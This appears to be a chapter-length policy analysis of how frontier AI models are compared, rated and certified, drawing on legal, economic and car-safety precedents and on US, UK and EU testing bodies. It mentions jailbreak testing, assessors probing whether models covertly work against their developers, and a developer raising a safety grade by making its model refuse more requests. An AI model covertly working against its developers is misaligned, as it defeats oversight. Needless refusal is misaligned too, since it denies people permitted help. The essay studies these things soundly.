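Environmental reviews have long compared alternatives. Under the US National Environmental Policy Act, a federal agency that plans a project with significant environmental effects must publish a statement comparing the project with a reasonable range of alternatives, including taking no action. For a new dam, the other alternatives might include a smaller dam, a different site or a programme to save water.

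Taking no action also has consequences. Without the dam, a town may run short of water or pump more from the ground. Likewise, if a developer holds back a model, defenders of computer systems go without a useful tool, while attackers may still have a competitor's model. The zeros in the invented table are only the baseline for comparing the other options in that example.

The US National Environmental Policy Act requires agencies to study alternatives but not to choose the least harmful one. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the Supreme Court held that the act prohibits "uninformed" rather than "unwise" decisions. An analysis of release options that set no limit on harm would have the same weakness, since a developer could describe a safer option accurately and still reject it.

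The comparison is also only as good as its list of alternatives. In *Simmons v. U.S. Army Corps of Engineers* (1997), the city of Marion, Illinois, wanted to dam a creek to supply itself and a neighbouring water district. The Corps defined the project's purpose as supplying both from a single source, so it never properly examined using two. A federal appeals court rejected the Corps's review. In *Muckleshoot Indian Tribe v. U.S. Forest Service* (1999), another court rejected a review of a land exchange that had considered only no action and two nearly identical versions of the exchange.

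Courts sometimes let agencies compare only a few options. In *Citizens Against Burlington v. Busey* (1991), an appeals court let the aviation regulator examine only two in detail, approving the expansion of an airport in Toledo, Ohio, or doing nothing. In 2025, the Supreme Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies on how broad and deep a review should be.

A developer could weaken a comparison in the same ways. If it defined its purpose as "making the model available to everyone", it would exclude partner access from the options. If it then compared only the first two rows of the invented table, the public service would have less harm and more net value than downloadable weights, although its harm is twice the limit. Tse and colleagues write that the question is often which release channel to use rather than whether to release at all. That wording could lead reviewers to leave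 out the option of not releasing the model, although the framework does suspend release for models in its red zone.

A list can also omit a better version of the proposal itself. Suppose the developer could block exploit creation in the public service, reducing the benefit from 5 to 4.5 and the harm from 2 to 0.9. This version would meet the limit and have a net value of 3.6, the highest of any option. OpenAI and Anthropic both chose arrangements of this general kind. An evaluation body should therefore require every list to include no release, partner access and at least one version with stronger safeguards, and should be able to add its own options.

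### Do people judge an option differently when they see it alone?

Psychological experiments suggest that the list of alternatives also affects how reviewers judge the proposal. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (1996), Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover.

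| | 10,000 entries, like new | 20,000 entries, torn cover |
|---|---|---|
| People who saw only one dictionary | $24 | $20 |
| People who saw both | $19 | $27 |

Most people don't know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a dictionary, but they can easily see that a torn cover is bad. When people saw both dictionaries together, they could judge the number of entries more easily and gave it more weight.

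In a second study, *Less Is Better* (1998), Hsee asked people how much they would pay for a set of 24 intact dishes and a larger set with 31 intact dishes and nine broken ones. People who saw only one set would pay about $33 for the smaller and $23 for the larger. People who saw both would pay slightly more for the larger, $32 against $30, since it contained everything in the smaller set and more. If reviewers read each report alone, a developer that publishes many test results, including some bad ones, might look worse than one that publishes only a few good ones.

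Bohnet, van Geen and Bazerman tested whether seeing candidates together changes hiring decisions in *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias* (2016). Participants acting as employers saw candidates' gender and their scores on a first round of mathematical or verbal tasks, and were paid according to how well their hire did in a second round. Some employers saw one candidate and could either hire that person or take a random one from the pool. Others saw a man and a woman together. About 51% of employers who saw a single candidate chose a lower performer, against 8% of those who saw two. Gender influenced only the first group's choices. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because employers who rejected a lone candidate had to take a random one.

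None of these experiments involved expert reviewers of AI models. Hsee's explanation implies that the effect should be smaller for experts who know the normal range of a measure, as a lexicographer would for the number of entries in a dictionary. But some familiarity may not be enough. In real auctions at a sports card show, John List (2002) also found that ordinary collectors bid less for ten good cards plus three poor ones than for the ten good cards alone, unless they saw both sets.

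Expertise may help less with AI than in older fields, because the tests change so quickly that even specialists have little sense of what a normal score is. Few people could say whether Astra's refusal rate on cyber jailbreak tests is good until they see GPT-5.6 Sol's much lower one, and even then they wouldn't know whether Astra's is high enough. Seeing options together can therefore help evaluators interpret a score, but it can also lead them to accept an option only because it is better than another. Evaluation bodies can guard against both misreading a score and accepting an inadequate option by setting the limit on harm before they see the alternatives, and then comparing only the options that meet it.

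## How ratings and certificates change what developers do

Developers usually know how an evaluation body will judge them, so they can adapt their models, their policies or the way they take the tests. Most of the AI evidence below comes from ratings of companies and of models already on the market. The main exception is a leaderboard that also lets developers test unreleased models.

Suppose an evaluation body attacks three developers' safeguards, which fail in 9%, 14% and 15% of attempts. If it certifies every model with a failure rate below 10%, the developer at 9% gains nothing by improving to 5%. The other two have a strong reason to get below 10% but no reason to go further.

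If the body publishes a ranking instead, the developer with a 15% failure rate can move up a place by cutting it to 13.9%, a change that hardly matters to the public. The leader can stop improving once nobody is close behind. The ranking would also still put one system first if the three failure rates were 50%, 60% and 70%.

### Yardstick competition

Andrei Shleifer's *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (1985) considers a regulator that sets prices for local monopolies without knowing how cheaply they could operate. If the regulator reimburses each firm's own costs, no firm has a reason to cut them. Shleifer proposes basing each firm's payment on the average costs of the others. A firm that cuts its costs then keeps the savings, and identical firms all choose the efficient level of spending.

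A regulator of AI could apply the same idea to safeguards by charging each developer:

*h* × (*x* − *m*)

Here *x* is the developer's own failure rate, *m* is the average rate of the other developers, and *h* is the harm from each extra percentage point. A developer can't change *m*, so every point it cuts from its own rate saves it *h*, just as if it had to pay for all the harm it caused. If all the developers have the same rate, nobody pays anything. Unlike a ranking, the charge rewards every improvement, including those that don't change a developer's rank.

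Shleifer assumes that the firms are comparable, or that the regulator can correct for their differences. He also assumes that the regulator can measure costs accurately and is willing to let inefficient firms lose money. Frontier developers fit these assumptions poorly, because they sell different products and their measured failure rates depend on the harness. Nobody has a reliable estimate of *h* either.

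Shleifer's scheme also requires that firms not collude. If every developer let its failure rate rise from 5% to 15%, each would still pay nothing. A few developers could sustain such an agreement more easily than hundreds of hospitals could. Public evaluation bodies mostly publish results rather than impose charges, so their comparisons create a weaker incentive than Shleifer's scheme.

### How much will a certifier reveal?

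In *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (1999), Alessandro Lizzeri asks how much a monopoly certifier will tell buyers if it wants to maximize its earnings from sellers. In his model, the certifier can test quality perfectly and announces in advance its fee and what it will publish. Buyers can't judge quality themselves and assume the worst about any product without a certificate.

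Suppose a product is equally likely to be worth 0, 5 or 10 to buyers.

| What the certifier publishes | Most profitable fee | Sellers who pay | Average income per product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact quality | 5 | Those with products worth 5 or 10 | 3.3 |
| Only that it tested the product | 5 | All | 5 |

The label "tested" is worth 5, the average value of all tested products, so even the seller of a worthless product loses nothing by paying for the label. The certifier earns more by publishing less, and buyers learn nothing from the label.

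If the worst product is harmful and worth −4, the certifier does better with a pass mark that excludes only that product. Products that pass are worth 7.5 on average, so the certifier can charge 7.5 and again earn an average of 5. Lizzeri also shows that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure.

The model doesn't fit a publicly funded institute such as AISI, which has no certificates to sell. Customers also readily buy AI models without certificates, and many potential victims of a dangerous model are not customers. Competition between assessors may not help in practice either, if developers can choose the most lenient one.

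Lizzeri's result is more relevant to private assessors that depend on developers for money or access. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the reports that developers publish about their models. Developers carried out 68% of the evaluations themselves and funded some of the outside evaluators. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) compares evaluators that depend on the companies they assess to credit-rating agencies before 2008, when bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds.

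*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes exit clauses that let a developer stop an outside assessor from publishing bad findings. The public could then learn only that a review took place, much as it would from the "tested" label. But Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR nonpublic information for its Frontier Risk Report without requiring the right to approve the report.

### When a coarse grade works better than an exact score

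In *Coarse Grades* (2018), Rick Harbaugh and Eric Rasmusen give a more favourable explanation for pass marks. They assume that certification is voluntary and costly for the seller, and that the certifier wants to inform the public. Exact scores can discourage sellers of average products from applying, whereas a simple pass lets them share the reputation of sellers with better products.

Suppose developers' models have safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and testing costs a developer as much as 45 points of reputation are worth. If the evaluation body publishes exact scores, only developers with models above 90 apply. The public expects the untested models to score 45 on average, so a developer with a score of 80 would gain 35 points of reputation, which is worth less than the test costs.

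With a pass mark of 50, the models that pass average 75 and the rest average 25. Passing is worth 50 points of reputation, so every developer with a model above 50 applies. The body assesses half the models instead of a tenth, and the public learns more even though each result is less precise. This argument applies to voluntary testing in the United States, but not if the law requires every developer to take part.

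Coarse grades can also increase effort. In *Grading Exams* (2010), Pradeep Dubey and John Geanakoplos assume that students care mainly about their rank in class. If exact scores decide the order, a much stronger student can stay ahead with little work and a weaker one may give up. With coarse grades, the stronger student has to work to earn a higher grade than the weaker one. Dubey and Geanakoplos also find that fixed standards motivate students better than grading on a curve if students' scores are independent.

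Frontier developers differ widely, which favours broad grades. But they care about revenue as well as rank, and a broad grade gives a developer just above a boundary no reason to improve until it can reach the next boundary.

### Testing many versions and publishing the best

Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, is the best-documented case of developers responding to an AI ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on about 2 million contests, 243 models and 42 developers from January 2024 to April 2025. It found that Arena let some developers privately test several unreleased versions of a model. It counted 27 private versions from Meta and ten from Google between January and March 2025, just before Meta released Llama 4, and none from academic laboratories.

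Choosing the best of several versions raises the expected score even if all of them are equally good, because the winner was probably lucky. If the measured scores vary around the true score with a standard deviation of *σ*, the highest score will be too high on average by about 1.5*σ* for 10 versions, 1.9*σ* for 20, and 2.2*σ* for 50.

Singh and colleagues tested this on the real site. They submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

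LMArena, which operates Arena, disputed much of the paper in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It replied that the scores of the identical copies were within each other's margins of error. That is correct, but a developer that can discard the lower score benefits from this random variation.

The size of the advantage is much less certain. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. These figures can't both be right for the same simulation, since testing more versions can't reduce the expected maximum. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points from 50 versions with 3,000 votes, and argues that the simulated figures depend on an arbitrary choice of variance. On Arena's scale, an 11-point advantage raises a model's expected win rate against an equal model from 50% to about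 51.6%, and a 50-point advantage raises it to about 57%.

LMArena also says that any developer may test several versions, and that its rules on unreleased models have been public since March 2024. By its count, Cohere, which employs several of the paper's authors, had nine early tests, more than OpenAI or xAI. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, because Cohere competes on the leaderboard and LMArena runs it.

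Under LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* of September 2025, a score based on votes from before release stays "preliminary" until the model receives enough new votes. A developer can gain an advantage by submitting many versions and hiding the losing scores, and fresh votes remove the part of that advantage that comes from luck. They don't stop the developer from choosing the version that voters like best over one that is safer or more accurate. The programmer Simon Willison objected that LMArena's first public reply did not address the incentive to submit many versions and hide the losing scores.

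#### Training for the leaderboard

Arena also gives developers data they can use to train their models to score higher on it. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. When they increased the share of Arena data in one model's training mixture from 0% to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks.

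LMArena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge instead of human voters. The experiment therefore doesn't measure the gain on Arena itself. It is still good evidence that a developer can raise a score on this kind of test without making its model much better at anything else.

Repeated attempts can also defeat a pass mark. If an unsafe model has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, a developer that submits 20 such versions has about a 64% chance that at least one will pass. An evaluation body can prevent this by recording every attempt and retesting the chosen version on new tasks before it issues a certificate.

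### Rating companies

A company rating assesses an organisation's policies and record, which can matter for all its models. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, governance and current harms. Seven outside experts graded the companies on evidence collected up to 3 June 2026, though not every expert graded every area. They graded against fixed standards rather than on a curve, and the institute averaged their grades.

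| Company | Grade, winter 2025 | Grade, summer 2026 | Score, summer 2026 (maximum 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

The ranking alone would be misleading without the grades. Anthropic came first, but its C+ is a poor result by the index's own standard. The difference between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud is too small to mean anything.

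Only Meta's grade rose between the two editions, though they aren't perfectly comparable because the institute added two indicators and one reviewer. The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause, in some cases citing competitors. Public grading evidently didn't prevent this, though the companies might have gone further without it.

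Some indicators are easy to improve. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) advised companies on how to raise future scores "with relatively modest effort", such as Anthropic publishing its full whistleblowing policy. This would make Anthropic more open, but it wouldn't necessarily make any model less dangerous. Companies also get credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

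A company's grade can't replace an assessment of its models, because a well-run company can release a dangerous model by mistake, and a company with an F can release a small model that could do little harm. The AI Safety Index includes benchmark results for each company's main model, but much of it covers matters such as who can stop a release and how the company treats whistleblowers. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores don't certify how safely individual models perform.

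Company ratings cover things that a model test misses, such as whether the company will act on a bad result and whether its executives can overrule the safety team. An evaluation body that relies on a developer's own reports needs to know both.

### Scoring what companies promise

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

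Comparing companies is useful because a company can hardly claim that a practice is impossible when a competitor has already adopted it. But matching competitors isn't enough to meet the standard, since a company that adopted the best practice found among its peers on every criterion would score only 54%.

These scores measure written commitments, which a company may not keep. They may also conflict with legal incentives. Stelling and colleagues award points for specific promises, while California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. A company could therefore reduce its legal exposure by promising less, unless the law requires certain commitments. Stelling and colleagues often found vague wording, which would be consistent with this incentive, although they don't show that fear of fines caused it.

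### How companies respond to outside evaluations

Ratings and tests improve safety only if someone acts on them. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by the Belfer Center in November 2026, Stephen Casper and three co-authors looked for public evidence that companies do. They reviewed 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026. From 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models, they selected 211 that identified a model or developer and described a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks.

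Of the 211 findings, 179 met the researchers' criteria for significant risk. The researchers then checked whether the company had publicly described a specific and proportionate fix, such as a new safeguard or an access restriction, and explicitly linked it to the finding. They found no such response for 154 of the 179 (86%). Governments took up 40 of the 211 findings in policy, but only one of these cases involved binding action.

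Some of the problems in the 86% may have been fixed, because companies may repair a flaw quietly for security reasons or credit their own staff with the discovery. Public records also can't show whether a company would have made the other 25 fixes without an outside report, or whether those fixes worked. But the result does show that the public can rarely verify a company's response, which is a reason to doubt that publication alone puts much pressure on companies.

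A certificate could change this if developers needed one to release a model, because they would have to satisfy the evaluation body first. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes the weaker measure of keeping unresolved problems visible in the assessment record. Each evaluation would also produce a public statement of its scope, overall result and limitations. If an assessor published only an overall grade, a developer could more easily leave the underlying problems unfixed.

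### Car safety: a legal minimum and a star rating

Carmakers have worked under both kinds of incentive for decades. A new car must meet legal safety standards before it can be sold, and separate programmes publish star ratings to help buyers choose. The US government began its New Car Assessment Program in 1978 with frontal crashes at 35 miles per hour, which involve about 36% more energy than the 30 miles per hour used in the legal test at the time. The government later raised the legal test for belted dummies to 35 miles per hour, phasing in the change from 2007.

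People in cars with better crash-test ratings are less likely to be killed or seriously injured in a collision. In *Correlation of NCAP Performance with Fatality Risk in Actual Head-On Collisions* (1994), Charles Kahane found that a belted driver in a car with good American test results had a 20–25% lower risk of death than one in a car of equal weight with poor results. In *How Do Euro NCAP Results Correlate with Real-Life Injury Risks?* (2002), Anders Lie and Claes Tingvall compared cars that had hit each other and found that the risk of serious or fatal injury was about 30% lower in cars with three or four stars than in cars with two stars or no rating. Comparing two cars in the same crash makes it less likely that the difference arose because careful drivers buy safer cars.

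These results show that the tests measure something real. They don't show how much of the improvement in car safety came from publishing the ratings, because laws, technology and seat belt use also changed over the same period.

Euro NCAP, the European rating programme, offers more direct evidence that ratings influence carmakers. When it published its first results in 1997, manufacturers complained that no car could earn four stars, but a Volvo did within months. The Rover 100, which was legal to sell, received one star, and its manufacturer withdrew it soon afterwards.

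Euro NCAP also tightens its tests over time. The Fiat Punto earned five stars for adult protection in 2005 and none in 2017. The car had changed relatively little, and Fiat could still sell it legally. A rating marked with its year can therefore reflect improvements in technology, but only if buyers know which year's rules it is based on.

#### Protecting only the side that gets tested

Carmakers have also designed cars to the test. In 2012, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American organisation funded by insurers, introduced a crash test in which only the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier. Several manufacturers strengthened that side. In 2016, the institute tested the passenger side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings, and only one would have earned a good rating there. The institute began rating passenger-side protection the following year.

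Designing cars to pass the original test still protected drivers, but the protection didn't extend to a very similar crash. Similarly, a developer that trains a model to refuse a known set of dangerous requests may leave it willing to answer very similar ones, and that gap would be harder to see. Evaluation bodies can keep some tests secret and change them regularly, but this makes scores from different years harder to compare.

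Car ratings also have an advantage that AI ratings often lack, because car buyers use them to protect themselves and their families. Euro NCAP at first rated pedestrian protection separately, and carmakers improved it more slowly than protection for people inside the car. In 2009, Euro NCAP made pedestrian protection part of the overall star rating. The EU had already set legal minimums by then. Victims of an AI-assisted attack are more like the pedestrians than the buyers, so a published rating is less likely to protect them without a legal minimum.

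### Would rankings start a race to be safest?

A safety ranking could lead developers to compete on safety if it influenced people whose decisions matter to them, such as large customers, insurers, potential employees and regulators. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI companies often respond to public evaluation when it could affect their hiring or relations with regulators. The early years of Euro NCAP show that such competition is possible, at least where customers benefit directly.

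The AI evidence so far is less encouraging. Leading companies weakened their promises while the Future of Life Institute was grading them, and few have publicly linked a fix to an outside finding. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI didn't answer the 2026 survey. They hold four of the five lowest scores in the index, though Alibaba Cloud is nearly tied with Z.ai. A company that doesn't care about its ranking has little reason to improve it, but it can't avoid a legal minimum so easily.

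A developer might also win a race for the top safety ranking by making its model refuse more requests, unless the ranking measured usefulness too. A developer might earn AILuminate's top grade the same way.

Capability rankings may encourage earlier releases. Arena lists only publicly available models, so a company can't take first place with a model it is holding back for more safety work. The lead can change within days. Google took first place on 14 November 2024, OpenAI on 20 November and Google again on 21 November. Singh and colleagues think such rapid changes are unlikely unless companies test several versions at once.

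None of this proves that a ranking led a company to release a model sooner or with weaker safeguards. Companies would still compete for customers, investors and staff if Arena closed. Capability rankings can also support caution. AISI, for example, uses a model's lead over earlier ones to decide how closely to examine it.

The operator of a capability ranking could reduce the incentive to rush by listing only models that have met a fixed safety standard. A developer would then have to finish its safety work before claiming first place. This would work only if customers and the press paid attention to that ranking, since a company that failed the standard could advertise its position on another one.

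## Which bodies can compare, and which can certify

To compare unreleased models, a body needs access to several companies' models on similar terms. To certify a model, it needs a standard to judge the model by. Refusing a certificate can keep a model off the market only if the law forbids release without one. None of the main bodies operating in December 2026 has all three of these in place. Most have access to unreleased models only because developers agree to give it.

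| Body | Legal power over developers | Access before release | What it publishes | Compares or certifies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI, formerly CAISI (US) | None | Agreements with five developers | Comparisons of released Chinese models, but little since July 2026 | Compares |
| Classified cyber testing under Executive Order 14409 (US) | None | Up to 30 days, if the developer agrees | No results | Neither: it decides whether a model crosses a threshold |
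| AISI (UK) | None | By arrangement with each developer | Selected results, often after a version is public | Compares |
| EU AI Office | Can demand information, evaluate, restrict, recall and fine | The developer's own report | Guidance on the rules | Neither: it enforces the law |
| Private auditors under state laws and bills (US) | Depends on the state | Depends on the state | Depends on the state | One California bill proposed certificates |

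### American agreements and a classified threshold

CAISI announced its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and later renegotiated them, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. Experts from other agencies can join the tests, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities.

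The centre can't make a company submit a model or delay a release, and it is small. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, while Sexton puts it at $15 million. Two former officials said staff now report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings, but others think the arrangement could bring the centre more prominence and money.

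President Trump created a second route on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order requires the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. A model that crosses a secret threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". Its developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The 30 days therefore end when the first of those partners receives the model, which may be well before the public does.

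The designation means that a model is good enough at hacking to need special handling, which is close to the opposite of a safety certificate. It doesn't cover biological weapons. The order also states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence or permit.

Outsiders can't check how the process works. The White House finalised the framework on 3 August without disclosing the document, the measures or the starting date (Wang, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, 2026). The framework was still secret on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). The Congressional Research Service warns in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that a voluntary process leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short. The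 Brennan Center adds that CISA, one of the three agencies in charge, has lost a third of its staff.

The US government has made its strongest interventions outside both routes. Sexton notes that it suspended access to Fable 5 through export controls, then lifted the restrictions without explaining its decision or what had made the model safe. Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release* reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit a model to users the government approved. The government can therefore stop a release without having to support the decision with public test results.

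A third arrangement is a voluntary accord between the White House and six companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the signatories agreed to hire by 31 December 2026 an external auditor to monitor model safety. They also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027. If each auditor uses its own tests, readers won't be able to compare the findings.

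### Goodwill in Britain, legal powers in the EU

AISI has a much larger budget than CAISSI but no more power to demand access to a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI's pre-release evaluations have found dozens of vulnerabilities, but that it relies on the companies' goodwill.

That goodwill depends partly on Washington, as the White House's short-lived request for American testing first showed. AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release but had no access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Losing access to one developer's models harms comparison more than single-system assessment, because AISI could still judge Astra against a threshold but couldn't compare it with one of its main rivals.

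A House of Commons committee wants to separate testing from the power to act on the results. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November, lists the lack of legal powers over model access among ten gaps in British safeguards. Under the committee's plan, ministers would decide how much risk society should accept, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and a new regulator would enforce the limits. The regulator could require independent verification and delay or prohibit a release, as the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* explains. Developers promised the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but each company sets its own threshold and judges whether it has met that threshold.

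The EU AI Office already has many of these powers. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and request access to source code. It can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But a developer of a general-purpose model doesn't need the Office's approval before release, and the Act creates no certificate for such models. The Office could internally compare the reports it receives from several developers, but this would be difficult because each developer defines its own risk tiers.

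### Auditors in Illinois and California

American states have mostly regulated the developer rather than the model. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, issue a report when they release a model and notify the state of serious incidents. It doesn't require them to get state approval before a release. Illinois has followed with a similar framework, SB 315, which gives independent auditors a role. An auditor who checks whether a company follows its own framework can find violations, but that check doesn't show whether the framework is stricter than another company's.

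Two other California bills from 2025 proposed ways to organise private assessors. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify models. Certification would have been voluntary, but developers with a certificate would have gained a defence in some lawsuits over harm. AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors, rules on their independence and a way to report misconduct, but no certification of models.

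### Which findings reach the public?

Most pre-release findings stay private, as far as outsiders can tell. Published comparisons mostly cover models that have already been released. CAISI has evaluated unreleased models, but its detailed public comparisons, such as those of Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, covered Chinese models that anyone could already download.

There are exceptions. In late 2024, the American and British institutes published joint results for an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and for OpenAI's o1. They had tested both models before release and compared them with models already on the market. But the Claude report came out four weeks after the model, and the o1 report about two weeks after. AISI's Zero Energy results, which compared models from only one company, also came out when versions of the Astra models were public.

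The terms of access explain part of this pattern. Executive Order 14409 makes access subject to nondisclosure requirements, and the Congressional Research Service notes that CAISI's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency. By contrast, nobody needs the developer's permission to test a model with downloadable weights. Security is another reason not to publish, since a detailed account of how an unreleased model breaks into networks could help attackers before defenders are ready.

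The US government has stronger political reasons to publish some comparisons than others. NIST says the agreements help the government understand the state of international AI competition, and a public comparison of Chinese and American models serves that aim. The government has less to gain from announcing that one American company's unreleased model is more dangerous than another's.

The White House restricted publication further in June 2026, when officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while the government put the executive order into effect, according to unnamed Wall Street Journal sources cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Republican Senator Ted Budd objected that open findings help other researchers and warn businesses about unsafe Chinese models (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume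 Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). CAISI still published its assessment of GLM-5.2 in July, and in October Scale AI published results from DualChem, a test it had developed with the centre. Some comparisons may therefore reach the public through private partners, although the centre no longer controls what appears.

### What a comparison demands

Comparing unreleased models from several companies carries more risk than reviewing one, because a single leak could expose every company's secrets. The Congressional Research Service warns that sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract malicious actors, and the attraction grows with each company that takes part. In March 2026, CAISI began working with the nonprofit OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*).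 If such methods work well enough, an evaluator could run the same test on each company's own computers and take away only the results.

The companies also have to grant access on common terms, and current arrangements don't guarantee this. NIST says developers "frequently" remove or reduce safeguards for CAISI's tests, so some may not. The executive order allows access for "up to" 30 days, so one company could offer the full period and another a week.

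Depth of access matters as much as time. According to ITPro, OpenAI's four outside assessors have different tasks. Apollo Research will look for signs that models could covertly work against their developers. METR will study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own tests of model behaviour, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. The assessors may find faults that no outside comparison would reveal, but their results can't be used to compare companies unless others give similar access.

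An evaluator can favour one company even when access is equal, because it decides whose model to test first, how long to keep looking for a jailbreak and whether to retest after a company fixes a fault. In a comparison, favouring one company disadvantages its rivals, who may not be able to detect the favouritism because they can't see the other companies' results. Advance knowledge of a ranking could also be valuable to investors.

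An evaluation body can reduce these risks by publishing the terms of access and the rules for retesting, even if it keeps the results confidential. It can let each company check its own results for factual errors without giving any company a veto. Staff who see the results should not own shares in any of the companies.

### Four weeks of testing, seven weeks at the top

The EU code treats 20 business days, or four weeks, as adequate for most evaluations. Epoch AI (2026) found that the leading model on its capability index kept first place for a median of about seven weeks. A comparison with the best available model can therefore be out of date by the time it is finished.

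To see how often, assume that the leader is equally likely to lose first place on any given day. With a median of 49 days, the chance of a new leader within *t* days is:

1 − 2<sup>−*t*/49</sup>

The signed US executive order allows 30 days for the government's own review. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, reports that a draft in May allowed up to 90 days and that some people in the industry wanted 14.

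| Length of the review | Chance that the leading model changes |
|---|---|
| 14 days | 18% |
| 28 days (EU code) | 33% |
| 30 days (signed US order) | 35% |
| 90 days (May draft) | 72% |

Unlike a comparative judgement, a judgement against a fixed threshold remains valid when rivals release new models. A model that can break into a hardened network in March can still do so in May. But the judgement can become outdated if a better harness reveals more ability or someone finds a new jailbreak.

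An evaluator can schedule comparisons in several ways. In a rolling review, the evaluator tests each model as soon as it is ready. With fixed cohorts, companies submit models by a common date and the evaluator tests them together. With a standing reference set, the evaluator keeps a group of released models available and tests them alongside each new one. The table is based on three assumptions: testing takes four weeks, models become ready at random times, and the evaluator has enough staff.

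| Schedule | Average time until results | Longest time | Are rivals tested under the same conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling review | 4 weeks | 4 weeks | Only if the tests and harness stay the same |
| A cohort every 4 weeks | 6 weeks | 8 weeks | Yes, within a cohort |
| A cohort every 12 weeks | 10 weeks | 16 weeks | Yes, within a cohort |
| Rolling review with a standing reference set | 4 weeks | 4 weeks | Through the reference models |

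Cohorts make favouritism harder, because every company faces the same tests at the same time. But a 12-week cycle delays the average model for longer than the median leader keeps its lead, and a company that is almost ready has a reason to rush its safety work to meet the deadline.

Short cycles don't solve the problem, because a cohort may contain too few models to compare. If five developers each finish a model every 12 weeks, at independent times, a four-week cohort will contain fewer than two models about 46% of the time.

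A standing reference set avoids the delay and reduces the confidentiality problem, since only one of the models in each comparison is secret. The evaluator can rerun the reference models whenever it improves its harness. A typical successful GPT-6 Astra run on AISI's Zero Energy simulation cost $429. At that price, 12 runs of each of five reference models would cost about $26,000, and staff time would probably cost more.

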